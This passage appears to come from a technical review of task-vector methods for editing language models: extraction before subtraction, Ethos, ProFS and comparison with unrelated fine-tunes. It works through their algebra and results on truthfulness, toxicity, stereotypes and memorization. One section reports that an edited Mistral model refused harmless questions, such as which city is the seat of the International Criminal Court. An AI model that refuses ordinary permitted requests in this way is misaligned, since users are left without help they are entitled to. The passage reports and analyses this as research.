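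Because LLaMA-7B had not learned to follow instructions, the adapters' task vectors should have a large shared part, so this is a good place to look for the damage that Hu and colleagues predict. The anti-experts were also nearly as capable as the experts, averaging 23.6 and 23.4 percent on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, compared with 25.1 and 25.0 percent for the experts. That fits the premise, although much of this ability probably came from LLaMA itself, and the paper gives no scores for LLaMA without an adapter.

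### Splitting the anti-expert row by row

Hu and colleagues treat each row of an adapter's weight changes as a separate vector. For a row v⁺ of the expert and the corresponding row v⁻ of the anti-expert, the procedure is:

1. Scale both rows to length 1.
2. Add them. The sum points midway between the two rows, and the method takes this as the "general" direction.
3. Project v⁻ onto the general direction. The projection is the anti-expert's general capability.
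4. Subtract the projection from v⁻. The residual is the anti-expert's deficiency.
5. Subtract λ times the residual from v⁺.

Suppose an expert row is (3, 4) and the matching anti-expert row is (4, 3). Both have length 5, so their unit vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which sum to (1.4, 1.4). Projecting (4, 3) onto that direction gives (3.5, 3.5) and leaves a residual of (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting the residual from the expert row at λ = 1 gives (2.5, 4.5). Subtracting the whole anti-expert row at the same strength gives (−1, 1), which removes nearly everything the expert had learned.

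### What the procedure amounts to

The five steps reduce to a single formula. The two unit vectors make equal angles with their sum, so the projection is always half the length of v⁻ times that sum. Substituting this into the last two steps gives

v′ = (1 + λ|v⁻| / (2|v⁺|)) v⁺ − (λ/2) v⁻

The method therefore subtracts the anti-expert directly at half the stated strength and also scales up the expert. If the two rows are equally long, λ = 1 multiplies the expert by 1.5 and subtracts half of the anti-expert, while λ = 2 doubles the expert and subtracts all of the anti-expert.

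The residual is also half the difference between the anti-expert's row and the expert's row, after rescaling the expert's row to the same length. So the method does use a matched counterpart, the expert. When the rows have equal length, the formula has the same form as (1 + α)z − αz⁻, with α = λ/2, which Liu and colleagues apply to next-word scores when they have no separate expert.

Under this formula, the edited matrix has a rank of at most 32, because rescaling the rows of a rank-16 matrix doesn't raise its rank, and neither does multiplying the anti-expert by a constant. Storing it exactly takes no more numbers than storing two ordinary adapters. Hu and colleagues warn that the edited matrix may have a high rank and therefore take a lot of storage, but that problem doesn't arise here.

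Treating the midway direction as "general" is harder to defend. Suppose the expert's row is (1, 0) and the anti-expert's is (0, 1). These rows are perpendicular, so they share no component, but the method still labels the (0.5, 0.5) part of the anti-expert's row "general". It subtracts the residual, (−0.5, 0.5), from the expert's row and gets (1.5, −0.5). This increases the expert's first coordinate by half, though nothing in the original rows justifies the increase.

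This case may be closer to real adapters than the first example. Hu and colleagues don't report the angles between their adapters, but *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.424 between adapters trained on the same image model and task with different random seeds. Some agreement is expected because both training runs begin with the same gradient, as Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera explain in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026).

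The cosines can be far smaller in language models. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, trained 150 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on one Wikipedia article and questions about it. The average cosine between two adapters was 0.0066, yet the adapters had learned a common skill, extracting answers from a text in the prompt. With an article in the prompt, an adapter trained on a different article gave 82 percent of the improvement from the article's own adapter. Pulici and colleagues also calculate that two adapters trained with identical gradients would have a cosine of only about 0.0018 if they started from different random values. As with the robot policies, the angle is a poor measure of how much two adapters share, so the direction midway between them need not represent a shared ability.

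The method can still protect shared competence. Suppose that both adapters improve instruction-following equally and that their effects on the model's output add up. Direct subtraction then leaves a fraction 1 − λ of the skill, which is 80 percent at λ = 0.2, 40 percent at λ = 0.6 and nothing at λ = 1. Extraction before subtraction leaves (1 + λ/2) − λ/2, which is all of the skill at any λ, as long as the rows are equally long. This argument makes no assumption about the rows' directions, so it works even if they are perpendicular.

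The angle does affect the size of the edit. If θ is the angle between the rows, the residual is sin(θ/2) times as long as the anti-expert's row. That is 71 percent for perpendicular rows, but only 14 percent in the (3, 4) and (4, 3) example. The same λ can therefore produce edits of very different sizes. The formula also explains the advice on Hu and colleagues' code page to use good and bad examples that differ widely. If the anti-expert is almost parallel to the expert, little remains to subtract.

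### Truthfulness

Hu and colleagues tested the edited adapters on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, a model must give the true option the highest probability to be correct. In the free-answer version, the model writes a reply and ChatGPT judges whether it is true. They also used HaluEval, which tests whether a model chooses a correct answer or summary over a fabricated one. The table gives percentages.

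| Expert and edit | λ | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, true free answers | HaluEval, answers | HaluEval, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, no edit | – | 33.3 | 31.3 | 69.0 | 47.4 |
| Direct subtraction | 0.2 | 33.5 | 32.3 | 70.6 | 49.6 |
| Extraction first | 1.0 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 70.3 | 48.1 |
| Extraction first | 2.0 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 72.2 | 49.3 |
| WizardLM, no edit | – | 31.3 | 25.0 | 75.8 | 47.5 |
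| Direct subtraction | 0.2 | 32.4 | 24.8 | 77.5 | 49.8 |
| Extraction first | 0.6 | 32.2 | 25.5 | 77.9 | 48.1 |
| Extraction first | 1.0 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 79.2 | 48.5 |

With the Alpaca-GPT4 expert, extraction did better than direct subtraction on TruthfulQA, but the gains are small. The largest multiple-choice gain, 2.7 points, is about 22 more correct answers out of 817. With the WizardLM expert, the share of free-form answers that were true barely changed. Direct subtraction scored best on summaries with both experts, but all of the summary scores are near the 50 percent that guessing between two summaries would give.

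These gains are also small for edits of this size. The anti-expert, the untruthful Alpaca-GPT4 adapter, scored 25.8 percent on multiple choice, 7.5 points below the expert. If the rows are equally long, λ = 1 moves the expert away from the anti-expert by half the distance between them, and λ = 2 by the full distance. If accuracy kept rising at the same rate as between the anti-expert and the expert, the gains would be 3.75 and 7.5 points, but they were 1.7 and 2.7.

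Extraction's advantage over direct subtraction did not carry over to OPT-6.7B, another of Meta's pretrained models. Multiple-choice accuracy was 30.7 percent before editing, 31.0 after direct subtraction and 30.6 after extraction at λ = 0.6. On HaluEval answers, direct subtraction raised the score from 63.3 to 69.7 percent, while extraction raised it to only 64.4.

### Repetition

The two methods differed most clearly when Hu and colleagues raised λ. Above λ = 0.6, direct subtraction on Alpaca-GPT4 made the text noticeably less fluent and more repetitive, and lowered truthfulness. With extraction, truthfulness rose without such repetition.

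One example is the question of whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life. The unedited expert wrongly favored the tortoise, as did the model after direct subtraction at λ = 0.2. At λ = 0.6, the model repeated sentences about the tortoise's shell. At λ = 1, it gave a one-line answer and then kept inventing further turns of the conversation, alternating between the two animals. A pretrained model that has never learned to stop after an answer often continues a transcript this way, so the output fits the estimate that direct subtraction at λ = 1 removes all of the instruction-following that the two adapters share.

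With extraction at λ = 0.2, the model's answer matched the unedited expert's word for word. At λ = 0.6, it called the tortoise slower but suggested that endurance might win the race. At λ = 1, it wrote that a hare is generally faster but that the outcome would depend on terrain, weather and the animals' condition. Hu and colleagues count this as increasing truthfulness, although part of the change is that the model became more noncommittal.

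The size of the edit probably doesn't explain the repetition. If we again assume rows of equal length, extraction at λ = 2 moved the expert further than direct subtraction did at λ = 0.6, unless the cosine between the adapters was above about 0.82, which would be well above the values measured in other adapters. So the larger edit most likely left the text intact while the smaller one damaged it, which suggests that subtracting the shared component caused the repetition. Hu and colleagues could confirm this by measuring the angles or by adding a random vector of the same length.

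### How much comes from enlarging the expert

In the main comparison, extraction subtracts much more of the anti-expert than direct subtraction does. At λ = 1, extraction subtracts half of the anti-expert, 2.5 times as much as direct subtraction at λ = 0.2. At λ = 2, it subtracts five times as much as direct subtraction. Extraction can subtract more because it also enlarges the expert, which might improve truthfulness by itself.

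One pair of results in the paper's appendix compares the two methods with the same amount subtracted. Hu and colleagues replaced LoRA with prefix-tuning, which trains a small set of vectors that the model processes along with the prompt. They used direct subtraction at λ = 0.2 and extraction at λ = 0.4. By the formula above, both edits subtract 0.2 of the anti-expert, so the only difference is that extraction also enlarges the expert.

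| Prefix-tuned model | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | HaluEval, answers | HaluEval, summaries | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.7 | 69.0 | 51.6 | 6.9 |
| Direct subtraction, λ = 0.2 | 32.3 | 69.8 | 52.9 | 10.1 |
| Extraction first, λ = 0.4 | 34.1 | 71.8 | 56.1 | 7.7 |

Extraction loses between 70 and 75 percent of its gain on all three accuracy measures when the expert is not enlarged. Leaving out the enlargement also accounts for most of the extra repetition. This is a single comparison on one model. The enlargement restores the shared abilities that subtraction removed, but it may also strengthen whatever made the expert more truthful.

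Hu and colleagues don't report a run that enlarged the expert by the same factor without subtracting anything. Such a run would separate these effects. If it raised truthfulness just as much, the anti-expert would be unnecessary.

Experiments with mixed datasets suggest that the expert and the untruthful adapter did not need closely matched training instructions. Editing the Alpaca-GPT4 expert with the untruthful adapter trained on WizardLM instructions raised multiple-choice accuracy to 36.1 percent at λ = 1, compared with 35.0 percent for the adapter trained on the expert's own instructions. Editing the WizardLM expert with the untruthful adapter trained on Alpaca-GPT4 instructions raised multiple-choice accuracy from 31.3 to 33.9 percent, but the share of free-form answers that were true fell from 25.0 to 22.8 percent.

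### Toxicity and basic abilities

For toxicity, Hu and colleagues gave each model 200 instructions, half of them toxic, and counted the responses that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.8. They excluded models whose repetition score reached 20, because the classifier is unreliable on broken text. In the table, ability is the average over six settings of three tests: MMLU, GSM8K and a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard.

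| Expert and edit | λ | Toxic responses | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, no edit | – | 12.5% | 25.1 |
| Direct subtraction | 0.4 | 10.0% | 24.5 |
| Extraction first | 1.0 | 9.0% | 24.1 |
| Extraction first | 2.0 | 6.0% | 22.6 |
| WizardLM, no edit | – | 14.5% | 25.0 |
| Direct subtraction | 0.2 | 16.0% | 25.1 |
| Extraction first | 1.0 | 13.5% | 24.2 |
| Extraction first | 1.4 | 10.5% | 23.7 |

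Extraction made a larger reduction in toxicity possible than direct subtraction did, but it also reduced ability more for each point of toxicity removed. The strongest edit of the Alpaca-GPT4 expert cut toxic responses from 25 to 12 out of 200, but it also cut correct answers on math problems with step-by-step reasoning from 23 to 13 out of 200. For each percentage point of toxicity removed, average ability fell by about 0.24 points with direct subtraction, 0.29 with extraction at λ = 1 and 0.38 with extraction at λ = 2. At the same λ, direct subtraction reduced toxicity slightly more, as would be expected if extraction subtracts only half as much of the anti-expert.

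Removing untruthfulness reduced average ability much less. For the Alpaca-GPT4 expert, average ability was 25.2 after direct subtraction at λ = 0.2 and 24.6 after extraction at λ = 1. For WizardLM, the figures were 25.2 and 25.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that both methods are comparable to the baseline, with "no significant decrease or loss in fundamental abilities". They found the model slightly worse at reasoning and better at following instructions with extraction.

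At the strength that worked best for truthfulness, direct subtraction didn't cause the damage that extraction was supposed to prevent. Shared competence suffered when the researchers increased the strength further. A developer tuning λ would stop before that point, so the main benefit of extraction is that it allows a stronger edit.

The tests could also have missed some damage, because the unedited experts had little ability to lose in math or the subjects MMLU covers. They solved only about 12 percent of the math problems, even with step-by-step reasoning, and scored about 33 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent.

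With the same formula and λ = 2, the Alpaca-GPT4 expert had an average ability of 24.8 after removing untruthfulness, but only 22.6 after removing toxicity. The toxic anti-expert was trained on online comments, whereas the untruthful one was trained on ordinary-looking answers to ordinary instructions. The expert probably matches the toxic adapter less well, so more of what the edit subtracts is unrelated to toxicity. Subtracting the untruthful WizardLM adapter also left the Alpaca-GPT4 expert's ability intact, at 25.2 with λ = 1, which suggests that the kind of text matters more than whether the instructions are identical.

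### Removing two traits in sequence

Hu and colleagues also removed both traits from the same expert. With the direct method, they subtracted both anti-experts at λ = 0.2, and the order made no difference. With extraction, they used λ = 1 for each trait, and the result depends on the order because the second step starts from an already edited expert.

| Expert and edit | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | HaluEval, answers | Toxic responses |
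|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, no edit | 33.3 | 69.0 | 12.5% |
| Direct subtraction of both | 33.8 | 70.1 | 11.5% |
| Extraction, untruthfulness first | 35.5 | 71.8 | 7.0% |
| Extraction, toxicity first | 35.5 | 71.6 | 5.0% |
| WizardLM, no edit | 31.3 | 75.8 | 14.5% |
| Direct subtraction of both | 31.3 | 76.8 | 16.5% |
| Extraction, untruthfulness first | 33.0 | 76.5 | 10.5% |
| Extraction, toxicity first | 32.8 | 74.7 | 11.5% |

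The formula predicts an order effect. Let a and b be the anti-expert rows for the first and second traits, and suppose that all the rows are equally long and perpendicular. The first step gives 1.5v⁺ − 0.5a. The second step enlarges this entire result by a factor of about 1.32 before subtracting half of b, which gives

v″ ≈ 1.97v⁺ − 0.66a − 0.5b

The method therefore subtracts more of whichever anti-expert comes first. Accordingly, average toxicity scores were lower when the toxicity anti-expert came first, at 0.097 compared with 0.115 for Alpaca-GPT4, and 0.154 compared with 0.162 for WizardLM. WizardLM gave more clearly toxic responses in that order, but only by two out of 200. Hu and colleagues call the effect of order significant, which seems too strong for a test of this size.

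Removing both untruthfulness and toxicity reduced toxicity more than removing toxicity alone at the same λ. The toxic share fell from 9.0 percent to 7.0 or 5.0 percent for Alpaca-GPT4, and from 13.5 percent to 10.5 or 11.5 percent for WizardLM. Nobody trained the untruthful adapters to be toxic, so subtracting them probably did not cause the drop. The second step also makes the expert larger, nearly doubling it in the perpendicular case, which could explain the drop by pushing the model more strongly toward the expert's usually polite answers.

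### Later tests

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested extraction before subtraction on harmful questions, many of them wrapped in prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The average share of safe responses rose from 43.5 to 58.9 percent on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3 to 53.1 percent on Mistral-7B. But on Mistral-7B, safe responses fell from 47 to 42 percent when the harmful questions came with attack prompts that the benchmark reserves for testing generalization. The paper's own method, which edits a single layer, averaged 86.7 percent on Llama and 96.8 percent on Mistral.

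Accuracy on factual questions was nearly unchanged, going from 55.2 to 55.4 percent for Llama-2 and from 51.2 to 49.7 percent for Mistral. But the fluency score, which is based on short sequences of words, fell from 6.66 to 4.14 for Llama-2 and from 5.34 to 4.29 for Mistral, the lowest of all the editing methods in the comparison. Standard safety fine-tuning also produced low fluency scores on Llama-2, so short, uniform refusals may explain part of the drop.

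The researchers also saw the edited Mistral model refuse harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court. They attribute this to overfitting, because the model imitates the safe responses in its training data. If the expert learned to refuse from those responses, enlarging it would strengthen the tendency to refuse. Extraction would then have a drawback that direct subtraction doesn't, but the comparison doesn't include direct subtraction.

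*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), a more recent study of detoxification across languages, left the method out because training the extra modules would often require large amounts of multilingual data.

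## Removing toxicity from OPT with a non-toxic counterpart

Hu and colleagues had no closely matched counterpart for their toxic adapter. In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained one on non-toxic comments from Civil Comments, which was also the source of their toxic comments. They combined it with a filter meant to keep only the toxic part of the task vector. They also ran each step without the other, so we can tell which one protects the model.

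### Singular value decomposition

The filter relies on *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction v in the input and produces output in one direction u. The singular value s is the strength of the response. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

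For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged.

These directions can also be used as axes to describe a change to the matrix. Suppose fine-tuning adds a matrix with rows (0.51, −0.49) and (−0.49, 0.51). All four numbers in the original matrix change by about the same amount, so no part of the change stands out. But along the new axes, the change has strength 1 in the direction (1, −1) and only 0.02 in the direction (1, 1). Dropping the small part leaves a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

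### How Ethos edits a model

Gao and colleagues worked with OPT and trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on its attention layers. Their method, Ethos, has six steps:

1. Fine-tune the original model on comments with a toxicity score of 0, from a set of about 23,000. Call the change in weights τ_c.
2. Fine-tune the original model separately on comments that score above 0.8, from a set of the same size. Call this change τ_t.
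3. Apply SVD to the weights of the non-toxic model, θ + τ_c, to get a set of axes.
4. Express the toxic change, τ_t, along those axes.
5. Set every entry smaller than 3 percent of the largest one to zero, and convert the result back into ordinary weights. Call it τ̃_t.
6. Compute the edited model, θ + τ_c − λτ̃_t.

If the counterpart learns exactly the shared part s and the toxic model learns s + u, then without the filter the edited model is

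θ + s − λ(s + u) = θ + (1 − λ)s − λu

The shared part, s, cancels exactly only at λ = 1. At λ = 0.6, the strength used in the main experiment, the edited model gains 40 percent of s, whereas plain negation would subtract 60 percent of it.

### What the counterpart and the filter each save

The researchers generated 200 texts from each version of OPT-1.3B with the prompt and toxicity classifier that Ilharco and colleagues used for GPT-2. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

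| OPT-1.3B | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5% | 0.222 | 12.52 |
| Anti-expert | 52.0% | 0.590 | 12.42 |
| Plain negation | 1.0% | 0.037 | 16.65 |
| Negation with filter | 1.5% | 0.045 | 16.60 |
| Negation with counterpart | 1.0% | 0.020 | 12.68 |
| Negation with both (Ethos) | 0.0% | 0.014 | 12.59 |

Plain negation raised perplexity by 4.13 points. Using the counterpart reduced that increase to 0.16 points, a 96 percent reduction. Adding the filter reduced it by another 0.09 points, or 2 percent of the original increase. The filter without the counterpart reduced the original increase by 0.05 points, or 1 percent.

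Cancelling the shared part explains the counterpart's role more simply than Gao and colleagues do. They argue that the counterpart aligns the axes, which lets the filter separate general knowledge from unwanted knowledge. But negation with the counterpart and no filter keeps nearly the whole benefit, and it doesn't use the axes.

The size of the edit is a less likely explanation. If the two task vectors are equally long, the edit with the counterpart is longer than plain negation unless the cosine similarity between the vectors is above about 0.83. That is about twice the average measured in image-model adapters, although the two vectors here shared a random seed.

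It's less clear how much of the drop in toxicity comes from subtraction. Gao and colleagues don't report results for a model with the counterpart added and nothing subtracted. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on non-toxic comments made it less toxic without any subtraction, so the counterpart may account for some of the drop here too.

The comparison also sets λ to 0.6, a strength at which plain negation does badly. When the researchers varied λ from 0.3 to 0.8, plain negation's perplexity surged once λ passed 0.5, so a developer using that method would probably choose a value below 0.6. With the counterpart, perplexity stayed low throughout. The algebra predicts this, since (1 − λ)s doesn't turn negative until λ passes 1.

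### Smaller OPT models

The counterpart was at least as protective in the two smaller models, again at λ = 0.6.

| | OPT-125M toxic outputs | OPT-125M perplexity | OPT-350M toxic outputs | OPT-350M perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% | 23.70 | 18.5% | 18.56 |
| Plain negation | 7.5% | 25.73 | 4.0% | 20.26 |
| Negation with counterpart | 2.5% | 23.63 | 5.5% | 18.31 |
| Negation with both (Ethos) | 0.5% | 23.59 | 3.0% | 18.30 |

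Perplexity ended slightly below its original value in both models. This makes sense if part of s remains in the edited model, because training on comments seems to help OPT predict Wikipedia. Even the toxic anti-experts had lower perplexity than the original models. The filter lowered perplexity by only 0.04 points in OPT-125M and 0.01 in OPT-350M.

The filter may be more helpful for reducing toxicity. Across the three OPT models, adding it to the counterpart reduced toxic outputs from 18 to 7 out of 600, and the average toxicity score fell in every model. It's hard to say why, since the filter subtracts less of the toxic vector and slightly increased toxicity when used without the counterpart. With one prompt and one training run per model, the improvement could be due to chance.

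### Alpaca-7B: the same formula without a counterpart

For a larger test, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca instructions to get τ_c and on toxic instruction data to get τ_t. Here θ + τ_c is Alpaca-7B, the good model they wanted to clean up. Subtracting λτ_t from it without a filter is plain negation, the same operation as Hu and colleagues' direct subtraction. Nothing cancels the shared part, so this experiment can test the filter but not the use of a counterpart.

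At λ = 0.5, toxic responses fell from 10.5 percent to 6.0 percent without the filter and to 5.0 percent with it. The difference between the results with and without the filter is two responses in 200. Doubling λ did not reduce toxicity further. Perplexity stayed between 5.26 and 5.27 in every version.

According to the algebra, subtraction at λ = 1 should remove whatever instruction-following the two fine-tunes share. The tests in the paper would probably miss this loss. The edited models scored about as well as Alpaca on five benchmarks covering knowledge, complex instructions, reading with arithmetic, programming and causal reasoning, but so did the original Llama-2, which had no instruction training. These benchmarks therefore can't detect the loss of what Alpaca learned from its instruction training. In one published example, the detoxified model gave a fluent, relevant answer to a harmless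 question about a journalist's opinion, so it had kept at least some ability to follow instructions.

### Stereotypes and memorized text

The pattern reverses for social stereotypes. Gao and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs that differ by a few words, one more stereotypical than the other. They trained the anti-expert on the more stereotypical sentences and the counterpart on the less stereotypical ones, then edited three sizes of GPT-2 at λ = 2. They measured collateral damage with a language modeling score, the percentage of cases where the model ranks a meaningful association above a meaningless one.

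Averaged over the three models and over gender, race and religion stereotypes, plain negation lowered this score by 2.7 points. Adding the counterpart recovered only 0.2 points, and the filter recovered another 0.6. For race in the largest GPT-2, some of the filter's gain came from a weaker edit. The model chose the stereotypical option 59.0 percent of the time without the filter and 60.5 percent with it, where 50 percent would show no preference.

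These closely matched pairs of sentences are well suited to training a counterpart, but this one probably learned little of the shared part. Gao and colleagues trained it on only about 48 sentences (8 steps of 6), compared with 480 to 720 (80 to 120 steps) for the anti-experts. Even a fully trained counterpart would not have cancelled the shared part at λ = 2, because the formula leaves (1 − λ)s, which equals −s. To cancel it at every strength, the formula would need to multiply the counterpart by λ as well.

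*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a more balanced design. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on answers that show a trait and another copy on answers that show the opposite, then uses the difference between their weights as the vector for the trait.

An edit can make a model worse at language modeling without reducing its bias. With Ethos, the smallest GPT-2's language modeling score on gender fell from 92.0 to 89.4, while its preference for stereotypes stayed at 62.6 percent.

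The memorization experiment used the filter without a counterpart. Gao and colleagues took 15,000 passages from the pretraining data of GPT-Neo, another family of language models. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly.

| GPT-Neo 1.3B | λ | Passages reproduced | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 44.7% | 11.29 |
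| Plain negation | 0.5 | 19.8% | 11.44 |
| Negation with filter | 0.5 | 20.8% | 11.43 |
| Plain negation | 1.0 | 3.8% | 11.80 |
| Negation with filter | 1.0 | 4.4% | 11.77 |

The filter lowered perplexity by a few hundredths of a point and left slightly more text memorized, about what a small reduction in λ would do. In the 125-million-parameter version, it did not change exact reproduction and raised perplexity by 0.02. Gao and colleagues suggest that the missing counterpart may explain these results.

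### Do large changes mark unwanted knowledge?

The filter is based on the assumption that large weight changes carry unwanted knowledge and small ones carry general knowledge. The reasoning is that a pretrained model already has much general knowledge, so further training on such knowledge changes the weights only slightly, while unfamiliar material changes them a lot.

But toxic language wasn't new to OPT. The original 1.3-billion-parameter model already produced toxic text 15.5 percent of the time on the test prompt. GPT-Neo could already reproduce many of its memorized passages word for word. By this reasoning, training on toxic text or on those passages should cause small changes, and the filter would discard what it was meant to find.

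General abilities can also cause large changes when a model lacks them. In the two-dimensional example at the start, the shared part was twice as long as the trait, so a size filter that removed only one of them would remove the trait.

The ablation supports the same conclusion. If the small components contained most of the general knowledge, dropping them should have prevented most of the damage, but perplexity only fell from 16.65 to 16.60. The large components were therefore still harming the model. A theoretical result from Li and colleagues may explain why the small components matter so little. They prove that, in their one-layer transformer, a task vector keeps its effect after rows with small magnitudes are removed. Their theorem concerns whole rows in a different kind of layer, but if it also applies here, the small components contain little worth preserving.

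Other methods try to identify the shared part without relying on size. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) compares each layer of a task vector with the same layer of an instruction-following vector, and reduces the weight of layers where the two are similar. Like the counterpart approach, this requires a reference model. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* applies orthogonality training earlier, during fine-tuning. In the largest CLIP model, adding this training to an existing fine-tuning method lowered target-task accuracy after negation by a further 10.2 points.

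### ProFS: finding toxic directions from pairs of texts

A counterpart can also be a set of texts instead of a model. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, used 500 pairs, each with a passage based on Wikipedia and a toxic variant of it. Their method, ProFS, needs no fine-tuning. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model, and handles each layer separately:

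1. Subtract the embedding of each non-toxic text from that of its toxic partner.
2. Average the embeddings of the non-toxic texts, and remove from every difference the part that points in the direction of this average. Uppaal and colleagues call this centering.
3. Apply SVD to the centered differences and keep the k strongest directions, where k is 2 for GPT-2 Medium and 10 for larger models.
4. Remove these directions from the output of one weight matrix in the layer.

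The last step computes

W_new = (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − … − v_kv_kᵀ)W

where I leaves a vector unchanged and the v's are the directions from the third step. If v₁ is (0, 1), for example, an output of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The formula has no λ because it removes the chosen directions completely.

Centering is necessary because toxic texts and their non-toxic partners don't match perfectly. They share a topic, so subtraction cancels most of the content, but their components along the average direction can differ. Suppose the average lies along the first coordinate, and a toxic text at (5, 2) has a partner at (2, 0). The raw difference, (3, 2), points mostly along the average. Centering sets the first coordinate to zero, leaving (0, 2).

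Uppaal and colleagues interpreted the directions by finding the tokens most similar to each one. In a middle layer of GPT-2, the average matched commas and words such as "the" and "and". The two strongest centered directions matched swear words, while the third and fourth matched words related to topics such as opinion and politics.

| GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity score | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|
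| Original | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| ProFS | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS without centering | 9.9% | 94.9 |

Without centering, the model couldn't finish "The quick brown fox" sensibly, and its toxicity score looked better partly because its text was broken. Uppaal and colleagues report that the average is nearly identical to the strongest direction in the uncentered differences. With k still at 2, the uncentered edit used one of its two directions on common words, so it removed fewer toxic directions than the centered edit.

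The results also depend on which layers are edited. Uppaal and colleagues got the result in the table by editing layers 15 to 24, the last ten. Editing layers 10 to 20 lowered toxicity to 32.0 percent and raised perplexity by only 0.7 points, compared with 2.8 for layers 15 to 24. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6 percent, even though the procedure for finding toxic directions was the same.

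### How ProFS relates to preference training

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They used 2,000 pairs for DPO and 500 for ProFS.

| Model | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: DPO | Toxicity: ProFS | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: DPO | Perplexity: ProFS |
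|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models, but it usually raised perplexity more. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, neither method removed much toxicity. The researchers also ran seven language and reasoning tests on the four larger models, and ProFS changed the average scores by less than a point. In a separate comparison on GPT-2, the decoding method of Liu and colleagues reduced toxicity to 13.9 percent, but its output was less fluent.

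The two methods are related mathematically. In a simplified model with one weight matrix, the first DPO update is proportional to the average over pairs of

w_n x_nᵀ − w_t x_tᵀ

Here x is the embedding of a text, w is the output vector of the token that follows, and n and t stand for non-toxic and toxic. This difference contains the toxic directions, but also the average direction and random noise. DPO reduces the noise by averaging over many examples, while ProFS uses SVD to pick out the strongest directions. Uppaal and colleagues therefore describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. In GPT-2, the first DPO updates overlapped with the ProFS directions far more than random matrices did. The derivation covers only the first DPO step, and a full run takes many steps.

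ProFS also needs less data than DPO. With 50 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 30.6 percent, while DPO left it at 47.4 percent. When the researchers swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels on half of 500 pairs, toxicity was 28.2 percent with ProFS and 51.4 percent with DPO.

Swapping the two texts in a pair reverses the sign of their difference, but SVD finds the same directions either way. The drawback of this robustness is that ProFS removes whatever most consistently separates the two sets of texts, without using the labels to decide which end of a direction is toxic. If the toxic texts also differ from their partners in slang or informality, ProFS may remove the model's ability to express those too.

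## Removing toxicity from Llama-2 by comparison with unrelated fine-tunes

A matched counterpart requires a second training run on carefully chosen data. Damirchi and colleagues avoid this by using models that other people have already trained. They compare a toxic task vector with task vectors from other fine-tunes of the same model, on subjects such as physics and the Roman Empire, and subtract only the part of the toxic vector that the others do not share.

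The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic text to make two anti-experts. They trained one on ToxiGen, a machine-generated set of statements that includes hate speech, and the other on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text from the internet. They downloaded the comparison models from Hugging Face. The paper's main text gives their number as seven, but its appendix lists ten. Three were trained on narrow data: physics problems, clinical notes, and questions about the Roman Empire. The rest include several instruction-tuned models, a model trained on 500 languages, and Meta's chatbot, Llama-2-Chat.

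Damirchi and colleagues describe these models as unrelated to toxic text. That is doubtful for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained to avoid toxic answers.

### Measuring overlap with projections

A change to a weight matrix can alter the matrix's output only in certain directions, which together form the change's *column space*. Singular value decomposition finds these directions. If they are the columns of a matrix U, the projection P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the column space.

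To compare two task vectors, the method multiplies their projections. In the simplest case, each column space is a single line. Let a and b be vectors of length 1 along the two lines, with an angle θ between them. Then P₁ = aaᵀ and P₂ = bbᵀ, so

P₁P₂a = a(a·b)(b·a) = (cos²θ)a

Projecting a onto the second line shortens it to cos θ, and projecting the result back onto the first line shortens it by the same factor again. So a is an *eigenvector* of P₁P₂, a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its *eigenvalue*, the scaling factor, is cos²θ. *On Kahn's flow conjecture* (2026) proves that larger column spaces split into pairs of directions that behave the same way.

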